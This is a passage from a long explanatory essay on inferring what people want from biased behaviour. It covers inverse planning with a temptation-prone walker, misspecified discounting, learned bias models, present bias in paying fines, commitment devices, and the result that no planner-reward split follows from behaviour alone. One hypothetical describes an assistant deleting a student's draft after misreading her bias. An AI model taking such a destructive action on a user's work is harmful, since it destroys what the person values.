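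A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how one lunch can outweigh two. Suppose a donut-lover goes straight to the donut shop on 90 per cent of days and takes the long detour on 5 per cent, while a cafe-lover who struggles with temptation does each on 40 per cent of days. The probability of two donut lunches and one detour is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.04, for the donut-lover and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, for the tempted cafe-lover. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is a tempted cafe-lover is 0.61. If a donut-lover would take the detour on only 1 per cent of days, it rises to 0.89. Evans and colleagues report the same pattern: the probability rises above 0.59 as they make high noise less likely in the prior.

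The prior over types matters just as much. If only one person in five is a tempted cafe-lover, the probability falls from 0.61 to 0.28, so after the same three lunches we would conclude that the person probably prefers donuts.

### What human judges thought

An imaginary walker has no true preference to check the answer against, so Evans and colleagues compared their learner with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the walk that ends at D2 or the detour. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier walks suggesting that she preferred the cafe. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest ratings for the walk that ends at D2, and avoiding temptation got the highest for the detour, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. This shows that people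 readily recognise temptation in a route, but these people had already seen evidence of which restaurant she liked.

The second experiment removed that help. Thirty-one people saw the walk to D2, 40 saw the detour, and all of them wrote their own explanations. For each walk, the judges and the learner agreed on the three leading explanations, but temptation no longer came first. Both ranked it below explanations in which the walker had a false belief, for example that she didn't know about D1, or a simple preference, such as liking the donuts at D2 better. Evans and colleagues point out that temptation explains these paths only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, like the 10.4 to 15 in the example.

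In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent of them said that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the learner's 59 per cent, but the match is weaker than it looks because one figure is a share of people and the other is a degree of confidence. They also give a 95 per cent margin of error of 7 points, whereas the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split. It does suggest that many people don't simply count choices, since nearly everyone who did would have answered "donuts".

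### What the learner takes for granted

Most of the evidence of conflict comes from the wasted steps. The cake-eater gives this method much less evidence, because taking a plate of cake requires no more walking than taking a plate of fruit. A learner could see the conflict in her behaviour only if she took some trouble to avoid temptation, such as giving the cake to a neighbour.

The learner also relies heavily on restrictions on the rewards, which in the examples come from the restaurants. A person who likes the donuts at D2 and also enjoys walking up the street towards the cafe might take exactly the same route without being tempted by anything. She is like Beth, who enjoys belonging to the gym. The learner leaves people like her out, which avoids the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found in the gym example.

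Finally, in the learner's output, the walker "prefers" the cafe because the cafe's rewards add up to more before discounting. One step from D2 she ranks the donut higher, 3 to 2.8. Her path doesn't show that the undiscounted ranking is the one to serve. Evans and colleagues assume it is, and if they had counted her ranking near the donut shop as her preference, the same estimates of $R$ and $k$ would have put donuts first. Their assumption is reasonable, and their judges seem to have shared it, but it is a normative assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

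### If the assumed weakness is slightly wrong

Suppose we accept that assumption. The learner still needs a good model of the weakness, and real people will never match one exactly.

Assuming the wrong discount rate causes limited error in the donut example. The true value of $k$ is 1, and the cafe's later reward is 14. If the learner assumes that $k$ is 0.5, it infers from the walk to D2 that this reward is between 9 and 11. If it assumes that $k$ is 2, the range is 11.4 to 19.2. Both ranges are well above the donut's total of 4, so the learner ranks the restaurants correctly but may misjudge how much better the cafe is. If it assumes no discounting, no value of the cafe's reward can explain the walk, and the learner has to attribute it to noise.

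Similarly, in the simulations in *Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, modelling the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. A learner could even model the wrong kind of short-sightedness, treating a person who ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps as one who discounts the future steeply, or the reverse, and still do better than a learner that assumed noisy rationality.

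Whether this holds in general is disputed. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, includes a theorem about tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any choice model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof depends on a person whose bias affects exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

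They also prove a more hopeful result, that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the choice model if behaviour responds smoothly enough to rewards. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less attractive as some reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as that reward rises further. Most natural biases they tested seem to satisfy this condition, though they found a simple navigation task where it fails.

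The constant in this guarantee can be enormous. For a short-sighted person, the theorem limits the gap between model and behaviour to

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\tilde\gamma$ is the assumed discount factor and $\gamma^*$ the real one. With two actions, a maximum reward of 1, and factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 200. On the same scale, the cake-eater differs by only 0.83 from a woman who chooses fruit 80 per cent of the time. A limit of 200 rules out almost nothing.

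The experiments are more reassuring than the bound. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As Hong and colleagues moved their choice model closer to the way these people played, the error in the inferred goal shrank steadily. But the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are far more pessimistic. They object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error, by the distance between reward numbers. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for cake are very close, but they can rank a person's options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a measure from 0 to 1 that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They prove that if the learner assumes even a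 slightly wrong exponential discount factor, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a level at which the two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

The reason is potential shaping again. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 cannot tell whether the rewards include an extra $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the person's real factor is 0.98, that extra amount equals

$$\big[0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

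The part in brackets makes no difference to her, but the last part does. Since $\Phi$ can be as large as we like, even a hundredth of it can be much larger than $R$. But an error in $\beta$ is harmless by this measure because it only rescales the rewards, as it did for the cake-eater.

Much of the disagreement comes from how many reward functions the learner considers. Hong and colleagues' tests had one unknown number, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorem allows any reward at any step. The donut example still worked with a wrong $k$ because its rewards came only from the restaurants. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might avoid their result, but the restricted set still has to include the person's real reward function. They also left open whether hyperbolic discounting has the same problem. Their later gym theorems concern ambiguity rather than wrong models, but use the same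 trick.

Assuming the wrong kind of weakness is worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

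Better predictions may not expose a mistake like this. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on mis-specified models, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of her days correctly. One that correctly infers her goal but gets some small details wrong could easily do worse.

### Learning the weakness from data

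Because choosing a bias by hand is so risky, an obvious alternative is to learn the bias from data. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people who walked around grids in search of rewards. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns rewards into actions, then searched for the rewards that made the network reproduce that person's behaviour.

This cannot work without assumptions, because any behaviour could come from many pairings of rewards and biases. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that they knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person's planning was close to optimal. In the first case, they gave the learner 7,000 tasks with the rewards and had it infer the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, they trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then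 adjusted it to fit the person.

They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. Averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person, learning the bias did better than assuming noisy rationality. The case closest to the donut walker is the naive discounter who also makes random errors:

| Method | Average over all simulated people | Noisy naive discounter |
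|---|---|---|
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% | 77% |
| Learn the bias, some rewards known | 90% | 99% |
| Learn the bias, starting near optimal | 86% | 76% |
| Learn the bias, with neither assumption | 3% | 3% |

Learning this walker's bias worked very well when the learner was given some of her rewards. Without them, learning the bias did no better than assuming noisy rationality. Providing those rewards requires knowing what she really wants on thousands of occasions. Researchers can arrange this in a game by telling players what to aim for, but they can't do so for everyday choices such as what to have for lunch.

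The method in the last row, which collected almost no reward, was also the best at predicting what people would do on new grids. For the noisy naive discounter, it predicted 69 per cent of actions correctly, against 60 or 61 per cent for the methods in the other rows. Anyone who chose a method by its predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring what people wanted.

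Neural networks also plan imperfectly, which lowered the reward considerably in these experiments. When the person was optimal, an exact planning model recovered 98 per cent of the possible reward, while the two learned versions recovered about 87 and 86 per cent. Better networks could reduce that loss but would not supply the missing assumptions.

### When weakness is informative

A learner that correctly models a person's weakness can use it to infer how strong her preferences are. A perfectly rational walker goes to the cafe whether its later reward is 5 or 50, so a learner can tell from her path only that she prefers the cafe. A naive walker with $k = 1$ goes to D1 if the reward is 5, stops at D2 if it is 14 and reaches the cafe if it is 50.

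Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this idea in several simulated settings. In one, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the learner tries to work out which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four, so the learner gains only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who plans three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them, and the learner gains 0.70 units. In small random environments, all but one of the biases they tried made people's rewards easier to infer, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

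This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues modelled people with other biases as noisily rational, the results were sometimes worse than if the learner had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead consider someone who is still learning, whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. In the simplest setting, a system that learns from watching her can do well by assuming that her latest action is her best option. It may not learn how much she values the alternatives, but it will rarely be wrong for long about what she should choose. The donut walker's average loss need not shrink, because she can give in on her hundredth walk just as she did on her first. Her latest action can therefore be poor evidence of her best option.

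### Recent attempts

Researchers have since applied the same approach to limits on attention and foresight. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers what a driver pays attention to from how the driver acts. The drivers were artificial, but the traffic scenes came from real roads.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from 52 real people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their learner assumes that people have limited foresight, which varies with the situation. It predicted 65 per cent of actions in the crossing task and 72 per cent in the driving task, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard learner that assumes unlimited foresight.

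Despite this improvement, switching to a more realistic choice model changed the inferred rewards only a little more than retraining the same model did. The two learners' rewards had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86, while those from separate training runs of the new learner had correlations of 0.80 and 0.87. A simple imitation program with no reward function predicted best, at 69 and 79 per cent. These figures don't measure which set of rewards is closer to what the participants wanted.

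Large language models are trained on a great deal of writing about temptation and regret, but this may not make them better at inferring what people want. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that they misread people's preferences from their behaviour, and copy people's choices even when those choices are poor evidence of what people want. Training on studies that clearly describe a behaviour as biased may even make a model more likely to show the same bias, so a model trained on accounts of the donut walker might learn to recommend donuts.

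Researchers also try to infer the preferences of language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what models choose in tasks designed to measure their preferences with how they play strategic games. In the control condition, the models seemed more concerned for others and for the environment in the preference tasks than in the games, where they favoured their own payoff. Estimating preferences and decision errors together improved predictions of the models' behaviour but did not establish a unique way to separate the two.

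## A parking fine paid on the last day

Someone who leaves an unpleasant task until the last day may be procrastinating, as the gym members who took two months to cancel seemed to be. Or she may have perfect self-control and be waiting for a less busy day, when the task would be less trouble. Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that timing alone cannot separate these two explanations, even for an observer who knows exactly how likely the person is to act on each day.

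### Present bias

Heidhues and Strack model temptation with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which is simpler than the hyperbolic kind. On day $t$, a person values what lies ahead as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

where $u_t$ is how good or bad day $t$ is for her. The long-run discount factor $\delta$ works like ordinary exponential discounting. The present-bias factor $\beta$, familiar from the gym study, applies once more to everything after today. (The rationality parameter in earlier formulas was also called $\beta$, but the two are unrelated.)

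Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8, $\delta$ is 1, and a chore takes 10 units of effort on Monday or 11 on Tuesday. On Sunday both days are in the future, so the effort feels like 8 or 8.8, and she plans to do the chore on Monday. On Monday, doing it that day feels like the full 10, while doing it on Tuesday still feels like 8.8, so she puts it off. If $\beta$ were 1, she would keep to her plan.

A third number, $\hat\beta$, is the value she believes her $\beta$ will have in future. It equals $\beta$ for a sophisticated person and 1 for a fully naive one. People in between know they will be tempted but underestimate how much.

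A person with $\beta$ below 1 makes plans and then overrules them, so it is natural to treat $\beta$ as the mistake and $\delta$ as a matter of taste. This is a normative assumption, and anyone who accepts it needs to know $\beta$ to work out what the person would want if she didn't make that mistake.

### Two drivers with the same record

Dora and Ellen each have two days left to pay a parking fine. A quarter of days are easy for paying, half are ordinary and a quarter are terrible. Each driver finds out which kind of day it is before deciding whether to pay. Missing the deadline brings a penalty of 10 on the following day. Both drivers have a $\delta$ of 1.

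| | Dora | Ellen |
|---|---|---|
| Present-bias factor β | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of paying on an easy, ordinary or terrible day | 2, 7, 12 | 2, 5, 12 |
| Average cost of leaving it to the last day | 2/4 + 7/2 + 10/4 = 6.5 | 2/4 + 5/2 + 10/4 = 5.5 |
| How that cost feels on the first day | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| How the penalty feels on the last day | 10 | 8 |
| Pays on the first day if it is | Easy (25%) | Easy (25%) |
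| Pays on the last day if it is | Easy or ordinary (75%) | Easy or ordinary (75%) |

If the first day is ordinary, Dora is right to wait, because paying would cost her 7 and waiting costs 6.5 on average. Ellen should pay, because paying would cost her only 5 and waiting costs 5.5 on average. But the 5.5 feels to her like 4.4, so she waits too. A reminder that got them both to pay on an ordinary first day would save Ellen 0.5 and cost Dora 0.5.

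An observer who knew that the trouble of paying on an ordinary day was 5 could recognise Ellen's present bias, because someone without it would pay on the first day three times in four. But observers usually can't see how much trouble a task is for someone else.

Heidhues and Strack's own example gives the drivers thirty days and lets the cost take any positive value. One driver has no present bias, while the other has a $\beta$ of 0.8, knows it, and finds paying less trouble on a typical day, with a median cost of about 1.6 against the first driver's 2.7. Each day, the probability that a driver pays if she hasn't already differs between the two by less than half a percentage point. On the last day it is about 73 per cent for both, so a high chance of paying at the deadline is not evidence of present bias.

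Parking tickets in New York City have a series of deadlines, with a further penalty for missing each one. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, asked whether these extra deadlines would help identify present bias. They simulated a driver without present bias who faced penalties after 20, 40 and 60 days. Then they modelled a driver with present bias, setting $\beta$ to 0.8, and searched for the costs that best reproduced the first driver's behaviour. When they lowered the highest possible cost by about a quarter, the two drivers behaved so similarly that no realistic amount of data would distinguish them.

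Heffetz and colleagues also consider drivers who forget the fine. Forgetting can produce patterns that the model cannot otherwise produce, so in theory it may be easier to detect than present bias. But they suspect that real records rarely vary in the ways needed to detect it.

### Guessing the shape of the costs

To estimate $\beta$ from records like these, economists usually assume a shape for the distribution of unseen costs and benefits. Heidhues and Strack show how much depends on this guess. They imagine a person with no present bias who has five days to do a task, and whose payoff from doing it is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range. The analyst knows the exact probability that she acts on each day, the mean and spread of her payoffs, and that $\delta$ is 1. Only the shape of the distribution is unknown. For a person assumed to be naive, the best-fitting estimates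 are:

| Assumed shape | Estimated β | Log-likelihood per person |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the truth) | 1.00 | −1.59186 |
| Normal | 0.82 | −1.59187 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | −1.59188 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | −1.59202 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | −1.59627 |

The right-hand column measures how well each version fits, and higher is better. A thousand people would be enough to cast serious doubt on the extreme value shape, but the normal shape fits almost as well as the truth. Even with 100,000 people, the total difference in log-likelihood would be only about 1, which is weak evidence. An analyst who tried the four wrong shapes and kept the best would conclude that this perfectly consistent person was naive with a $\beta$ of 0.82.

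The logistic row is closest to standard practice in value learning, because noisy rationality implies logistic noise for a choice between two options. A learner that made this assumption would infer a considerable weakness in a person who has none.

More data does not always help. The estimates stay well below 1 even when the analyst has 30 or 60 days of data instead of five. In another version, where the person really is naive and has a $\beta$ of 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as the number of days grows.

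### What the timing can rule out

The timing of a task can show that the whole model is wrong. If the costs come from the same distribution every day, Heidhues and Strack prove that a person who has not yet acted never becomes less likely to act as the deadline approaches. This holds for any $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\hat\beta$. With fewer days left there are fewer chances of an easy one, so she gradually becomes less choosy. If one driver's probability of paying fell from one day to the next, something else would have to be going on. (In a mixed group it can fall simply because the prompt payers drop out.)

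Heidhues and Strack's main theorem is that the timing can rule out nothing else. For any record in which the probability never falls, and any $\beta$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some distribution of costs, the same every day, would make a person with those discount factors produce exactly that record. They prove this for people who are either fully sophisticated or fully naive.

The reason is that a person's decision to wait depends both on how she discounts and on what she hopes to gain from a better day, so we can offset a change in the discounting by changing the costs. For a sophisticated person, the proof sets one possible cost for each day at the level where she would be undecided, then chooses the probability of each cost so that she acts as often as the record shows. These probabilities are given by a set of linear equations that always has a solution.

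Even an analyst who knows the mean and variance of the costs cannot rule out a perfectly patient and consistent person if the penalty is unknown. Adding the same amount to every cost and to the penalty doesn't change what such a person does, and neither does multiplying them all by the same positive number, so we can give her costs any mean and variance we like. An objection that some of these distributions are absurd, like any evidence for present bias, would have to rest on finer features of the distribution, such as whether it is symmetrical.

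### When the rewards can vary

Heidhues and Strack fix the rewards and let the shape of the randomness vary. An older result fixes the shape of the randomness and lets the rewards vary. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that choices cannot reveal how people discount if their rewards may differ freely from one situation to another. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a version that includes present bias. They assume the observer knows the probability of every choice in every situation, how choices lead to later situations, and the shape of the randomness. Then for any $\beta$ and $\delta$, exactly one set of rewards fits, once the reward of one option is fixed at zero.

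The proof works backwards from the last period, where there is no future to consider and the choice probabilities give the rewards directly. One period earlier, the choices reflect immediate rewards plus $\beta\delta$ times the value of what follows. For the cake-eater,

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{cake})}{P(\text{fruit})} = \big[u(\text{cake}) - u(\text{fruit})\big] - \beta\delta \times (\text{what fruit adds to tomorrow})$$

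She eats cake on 80 evenings in 100, so the left side is 1.39. Suppose the learner has worked out that fruit tonight would make tomorrow better by 2. The immediate advantage of cake must then be $1.39 + 2\beta\delta$. Different values of $\beta\delta$ fit her choices equally well. If $\beta\delta$ is 1, she gives tomorrow its full weight and the advantage is 3.39, so she loves cake and knowingly accepts a worse tomorrow to have it. If $\beta\delta$ is 0.1, the advantage is 1.59, so she likes cake less but hardly cares about tomorrow.

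This result assumes a particular kind of choice model and fixes the noise, so it is narrower than the ambiguity that appears when any choice model is allowed. Other results are more hopeful. Sandroni, in *Akrasia, instincts and revealed preferences*, extends the standard theory of choice to cover one form of akrasia and works out which observable choices would reveal it. He concludes that we can establish akrasia from evidence. But we first have to accept his account of the form it takes.

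### Impatience or temptation?

A learner can make progress if it knows that some situations offer the same immediate reward but lead to different futures. Abbring and colleagues use the example of margarine. Other brands' prices this week don't affect how much a shopper enjoys her chosen brand. But they help predict future prices, and buying a brand now makes her more attached to it later. If her choice between that brand and another kind of spread changes when only the rivals' prices change, she must be thinking ahead.

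With two such comparisons and at least three periods, Abbring and colleagues show that usually only a limited number of pairs of $\beta$ and $\delta$ fit the choices of a sophisticated person. In the simplest case there is just one. But the product $\beta\delta$ is much easier to estimate than either factor alone. Compare someone whose $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.5 with someone who has these the other way round:

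| | Weight on today | Weight on tomorrow (βδ) | Weight on the day after (βδ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8, δ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| β = 0.5, δ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

They treat tomorrow identically, so the learner cannot tell them apart from two periods of data. With a third period, the learner has to detect the difference between 0.2 and 0.32 from its indirect effect on today's choices, and those choices depend mostly on the product.

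Abbring and colleagues tried this on data for a million simulated people with $\beta$ at 0.8 and $\delta$ at 0.5. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both values. When they repeated the exercise on 100 random data sets, the estimates were spread along the curve $\beta\delta = 0.4$, so the product was fairly accurate but the separate estimates of $\beta$ and $\delta$ were not.

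When they fitted a model without present bias to such data, they got a $\delta$ of 0.40. A learner using that model would infer that the person is very impatient and that her choices express her considered view, when much of her impatience comes from extra weight on the present that she would reject in advance.

### Better evidence

Heidhues and Strack stress that these results concern particular kinds of data and that present bias may still explain much last-minute behaviour. A researcher could ask how much a person would pay to have someone else take over the task. On the first evening, Dora would pay up to 6.5 and Ellen only 4.4. A researcher can't infer $\beta$ from a single answer, since a person with an easier task would also offer less, but can infer it from a series of answers. The value of waiting should fall quickly as the days run out if someone is waiting for a day when the task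 is easier, and more slowly if she mainly wants to avoid doing it now.

Heidhues and Strack calculate how much this helps in their five-day example, where the true $\beta$ is 1. Even if the analyst knows that $\delta$ is 1, any $\beta$ from 0.82 to 1.28 fits the data, so the answers are nearly useless. With 20 days of answers, the analyst can estimate $\beta$ closely, but only if they know $\delta$. Otherwise, a $\beta$ of 0.84 still fits.

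Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for *preference reversals* instead, like the earlier flip between \$100 and \$110. A reversal is much more direct evidence of present bias than the date someone paid a fine. It still requires an assumption about rewards, since a person who needs money today might make the same choices without that bias.

Asking people about the same decision twice, once in advance and once when the moment comes, is better still. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) did this with money and tedious work in *Working Over Time*. They found very little inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more in choices about work. Work is the better test because a person bears the effort on the day she does it, whereas if she can borrow or save, she need not spend a payment on the day she receives it.

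Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again when the work was about to start. Workers showed far more present bias when their choice was certain to take effect. Experiments that leave people unsure which of their choices will count could therefore underestimate temptation.

Reversals can have other causes too. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that a person whose discount factor varies at random can reverse her choices. In a work experiment by Gibson and his co-authors, people's responses to information about their past choices ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency. The results fitted optimism, which is closer to the mistake Carol made when she underestimated the effort and joined the gym. Telling an optimist how her earlier plans turned out may be enough to help her.

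### Who wants to be tied down?

A *commitment device* is a restriction a person places on her own later choices, such as a savings account she can't open until December. Someone who never expects to act against her present wishes has no reason to pay for one. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a person who pays must therefore be present-biased and at least partly aware of it.

The absence of demand for commitment proves much less. Naive people see no need for commitment, and even a sophisticated person may not want the kind on offer. Suppose that on the day before her two days begin, Ellen could shorten the deadline to one day. Doing so would raise her expected cost from about 4.6 to 5.5. She knows she may procrastinate if she has two days, but that adds only 0.25 to her expected cost, and the second chance of an easy day saves her more. Heidhues and Strack prove that nobody in their model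 ever wants an earlier deadline, however present-biased they are.

If people do accept a restriction, that seems like good evidence of a self-control problem. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, using an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 participants. They offered contracts that could lose a participant money but never gain her any. For example, she could trade a guaranteed payment for one of the same size that she would receive only if she went to the gym often enough. The only good reason to accept was to make herself go.

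Many people accepted, and the contracts did increase attendance. But Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that penalised people for going too often, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Present bias cannot explain both choices, because it makes people exercise too little when the effort is immediate and the benefits come later, and a penalty for going can only make that worse. Some people may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt that accepting was the right thing to do in an experiment. The other half were not necessarily sophisticated, since someone choosing carelessly will sometimes accept only one of the two.

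Two further findings support this. Whether people accepted a contract had little connection with separate measures of their time inconsistency or their awareness of it. When Carrera and colleagues gave some participants information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Demand should have risen if people wanted the contracts because they knew their own weakness. A likely explanation is that some had expected to meet the target easily and thought the contract would cost them nothing.

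By contrast, Augenblick and colleagues found that people who showed more present bias in scheduling work were also more likely to want a binding commitment. Demand for commitment can therefore be evidence of present bias, at least when the commitment covers the same task in which people have reversed their choices, but it is weak evidence on its own. A system that locked in everyone who accepted a restriction would bind many people who had no use for it. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering their contracts made participants worse off overall, and that paying people a little for each visit would have increased attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

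## A complete record of everything a person would do

A payment date or a walk through town is weak evidence of what a person wants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examines whether more evidence would be enough in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem assumes a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and a table listing what one particular person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even under these assumptions.

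The cake-eater's table would list what she would do at every possible dinner, including ones where the cake costs twice as much, her doctor phones during dessert, or a friend asks her which plate she ought to choose. It would also include her answers to questions, since answering is something she does.

A machine with this table could imitate her perfectly, so it would buy cake as often as she does. To do better, it has to depart from the table somewhere, but the table doesn't mark which entries are mistakes. The choice model has to identify the mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the part that describes errors "the main affair". Checking predictions, the usual way to improve a model, doesn't help here, because every choice model that reproduces the table predicts equally well. Shah and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried to learn people's biases from data.

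Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they are good enough for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain is built to achieve doesn't help much either, because the most likely answer is reproductive success, and people don't want a shopping assistant to pursue that goal.

### Any reward function fits

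*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the table alone is not enough to solve the problem. The paper calls the choice model a *planner*, a rule $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The machine is given all of $\pi$ and has to split it into $p$ and $R$.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, we can start with the cake-eater's table and any reward function, such as one that gives points only for collecting stamps. We then define a planner that outputs her table whatever reward function it receives. If we give it the stamp-collecting rewards, it outputs everything she would ever do. So the theory that she cares only about stamps and plans in this way fits her behaviour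 perfectly.

The planner in the proof is absurd. But calling it absurd is a judgement about how people pursue their goals, and the table doesn't contain that judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. They also put it in terms of probability:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

To calculate how likely her behaviour is if she wants $R$, a learner needs a prior probability $P(p)$ for each way of planning. The learner that watched the donut walker had a prior that ruled out walkers who head for whatever they like least.

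In the gym example, the learner knew Ann's choice model and could use a new situation, such as the offer of a pill, to tell her apart from Beth. Here the table already shows what the person does in every situation, so new situations add no information.

### One slice of cake, read three ways

Suppose the cake-eater takes the cake tonight. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme readings that fit this act and everything else she does. They call these readings degenerate.

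| Reading | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted exactly that | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| She wanted the reverse and always fails | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| She wants nothing and just acts | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever the rewards are |

If she wants to do exactly what her table records, every action in it gets a reward of 1 and every alternative gets 0, so a machine serving her would copy her. If she always fails to do what she wants, the machine should do anything except what she would do. It would correctly bring her fruit, but it would also accelerate wherever she would brake. If she wants nothing, it doesn't matter what the machine does.

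She herself would accept a less extreme reading, in which she ranks fruit higher and usually acts on her rankings but fails to at dessert. This reading also fits the table, but no better than the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could do if it can't tell which reward function is right. The theorem concerns *regret*, the reward the machine loses compared with the best policy. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

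For example, with one decision and rewards from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to bring something worth −1 when the alternative was worth 1, a regret of 2. A machine that always brings cake risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin risks an average regret of 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst case.

The general argument is similar. Let $R$ be the reward function with the widest gap, $M$, between its best and worst policies. If the machine's policy falls in the lower half of that gap, its regret under $R$ is at least $M/2$. If it falls in the upper half, reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy under $R$ the best, and the machine's policy is then at least $M/2$ below it. The table can't rule out regret this large, though the machine won't necessarily do so badly.

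### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. One formal measure of simplicity is *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A very short program can produce a table that says "cake" a million times, but a list of a million random choices needs a program about as long as the list. One might hope that preferring the simplest theory would rule out the stamp collector and the woman who always fails.

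Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour also produce the table, by applying one to the other. So the shortest program for the table is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
2. A program for the table needs only a few more lines to become one of the three extreme readings. For "she wanted exactly that", the extra lines say: give a reward of 1 if the action matches the table and 0 otherwise.
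3. So all three extreme readings are within a few lines of the simplest pair that fits.

Reversing signs causes another problem. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The two minus signs cancel. So if the sensible reading is that she values fruit, health and her friends but is weak-willed about dessert, another reading of nearly the same length is that she hates all three and is very bad at avoiding them. Minus signs add length, which should count against the reversed reading, but it isn't obvious which reading is reversed, since "choose the lowest cost" is as short as "choose the highest reward".

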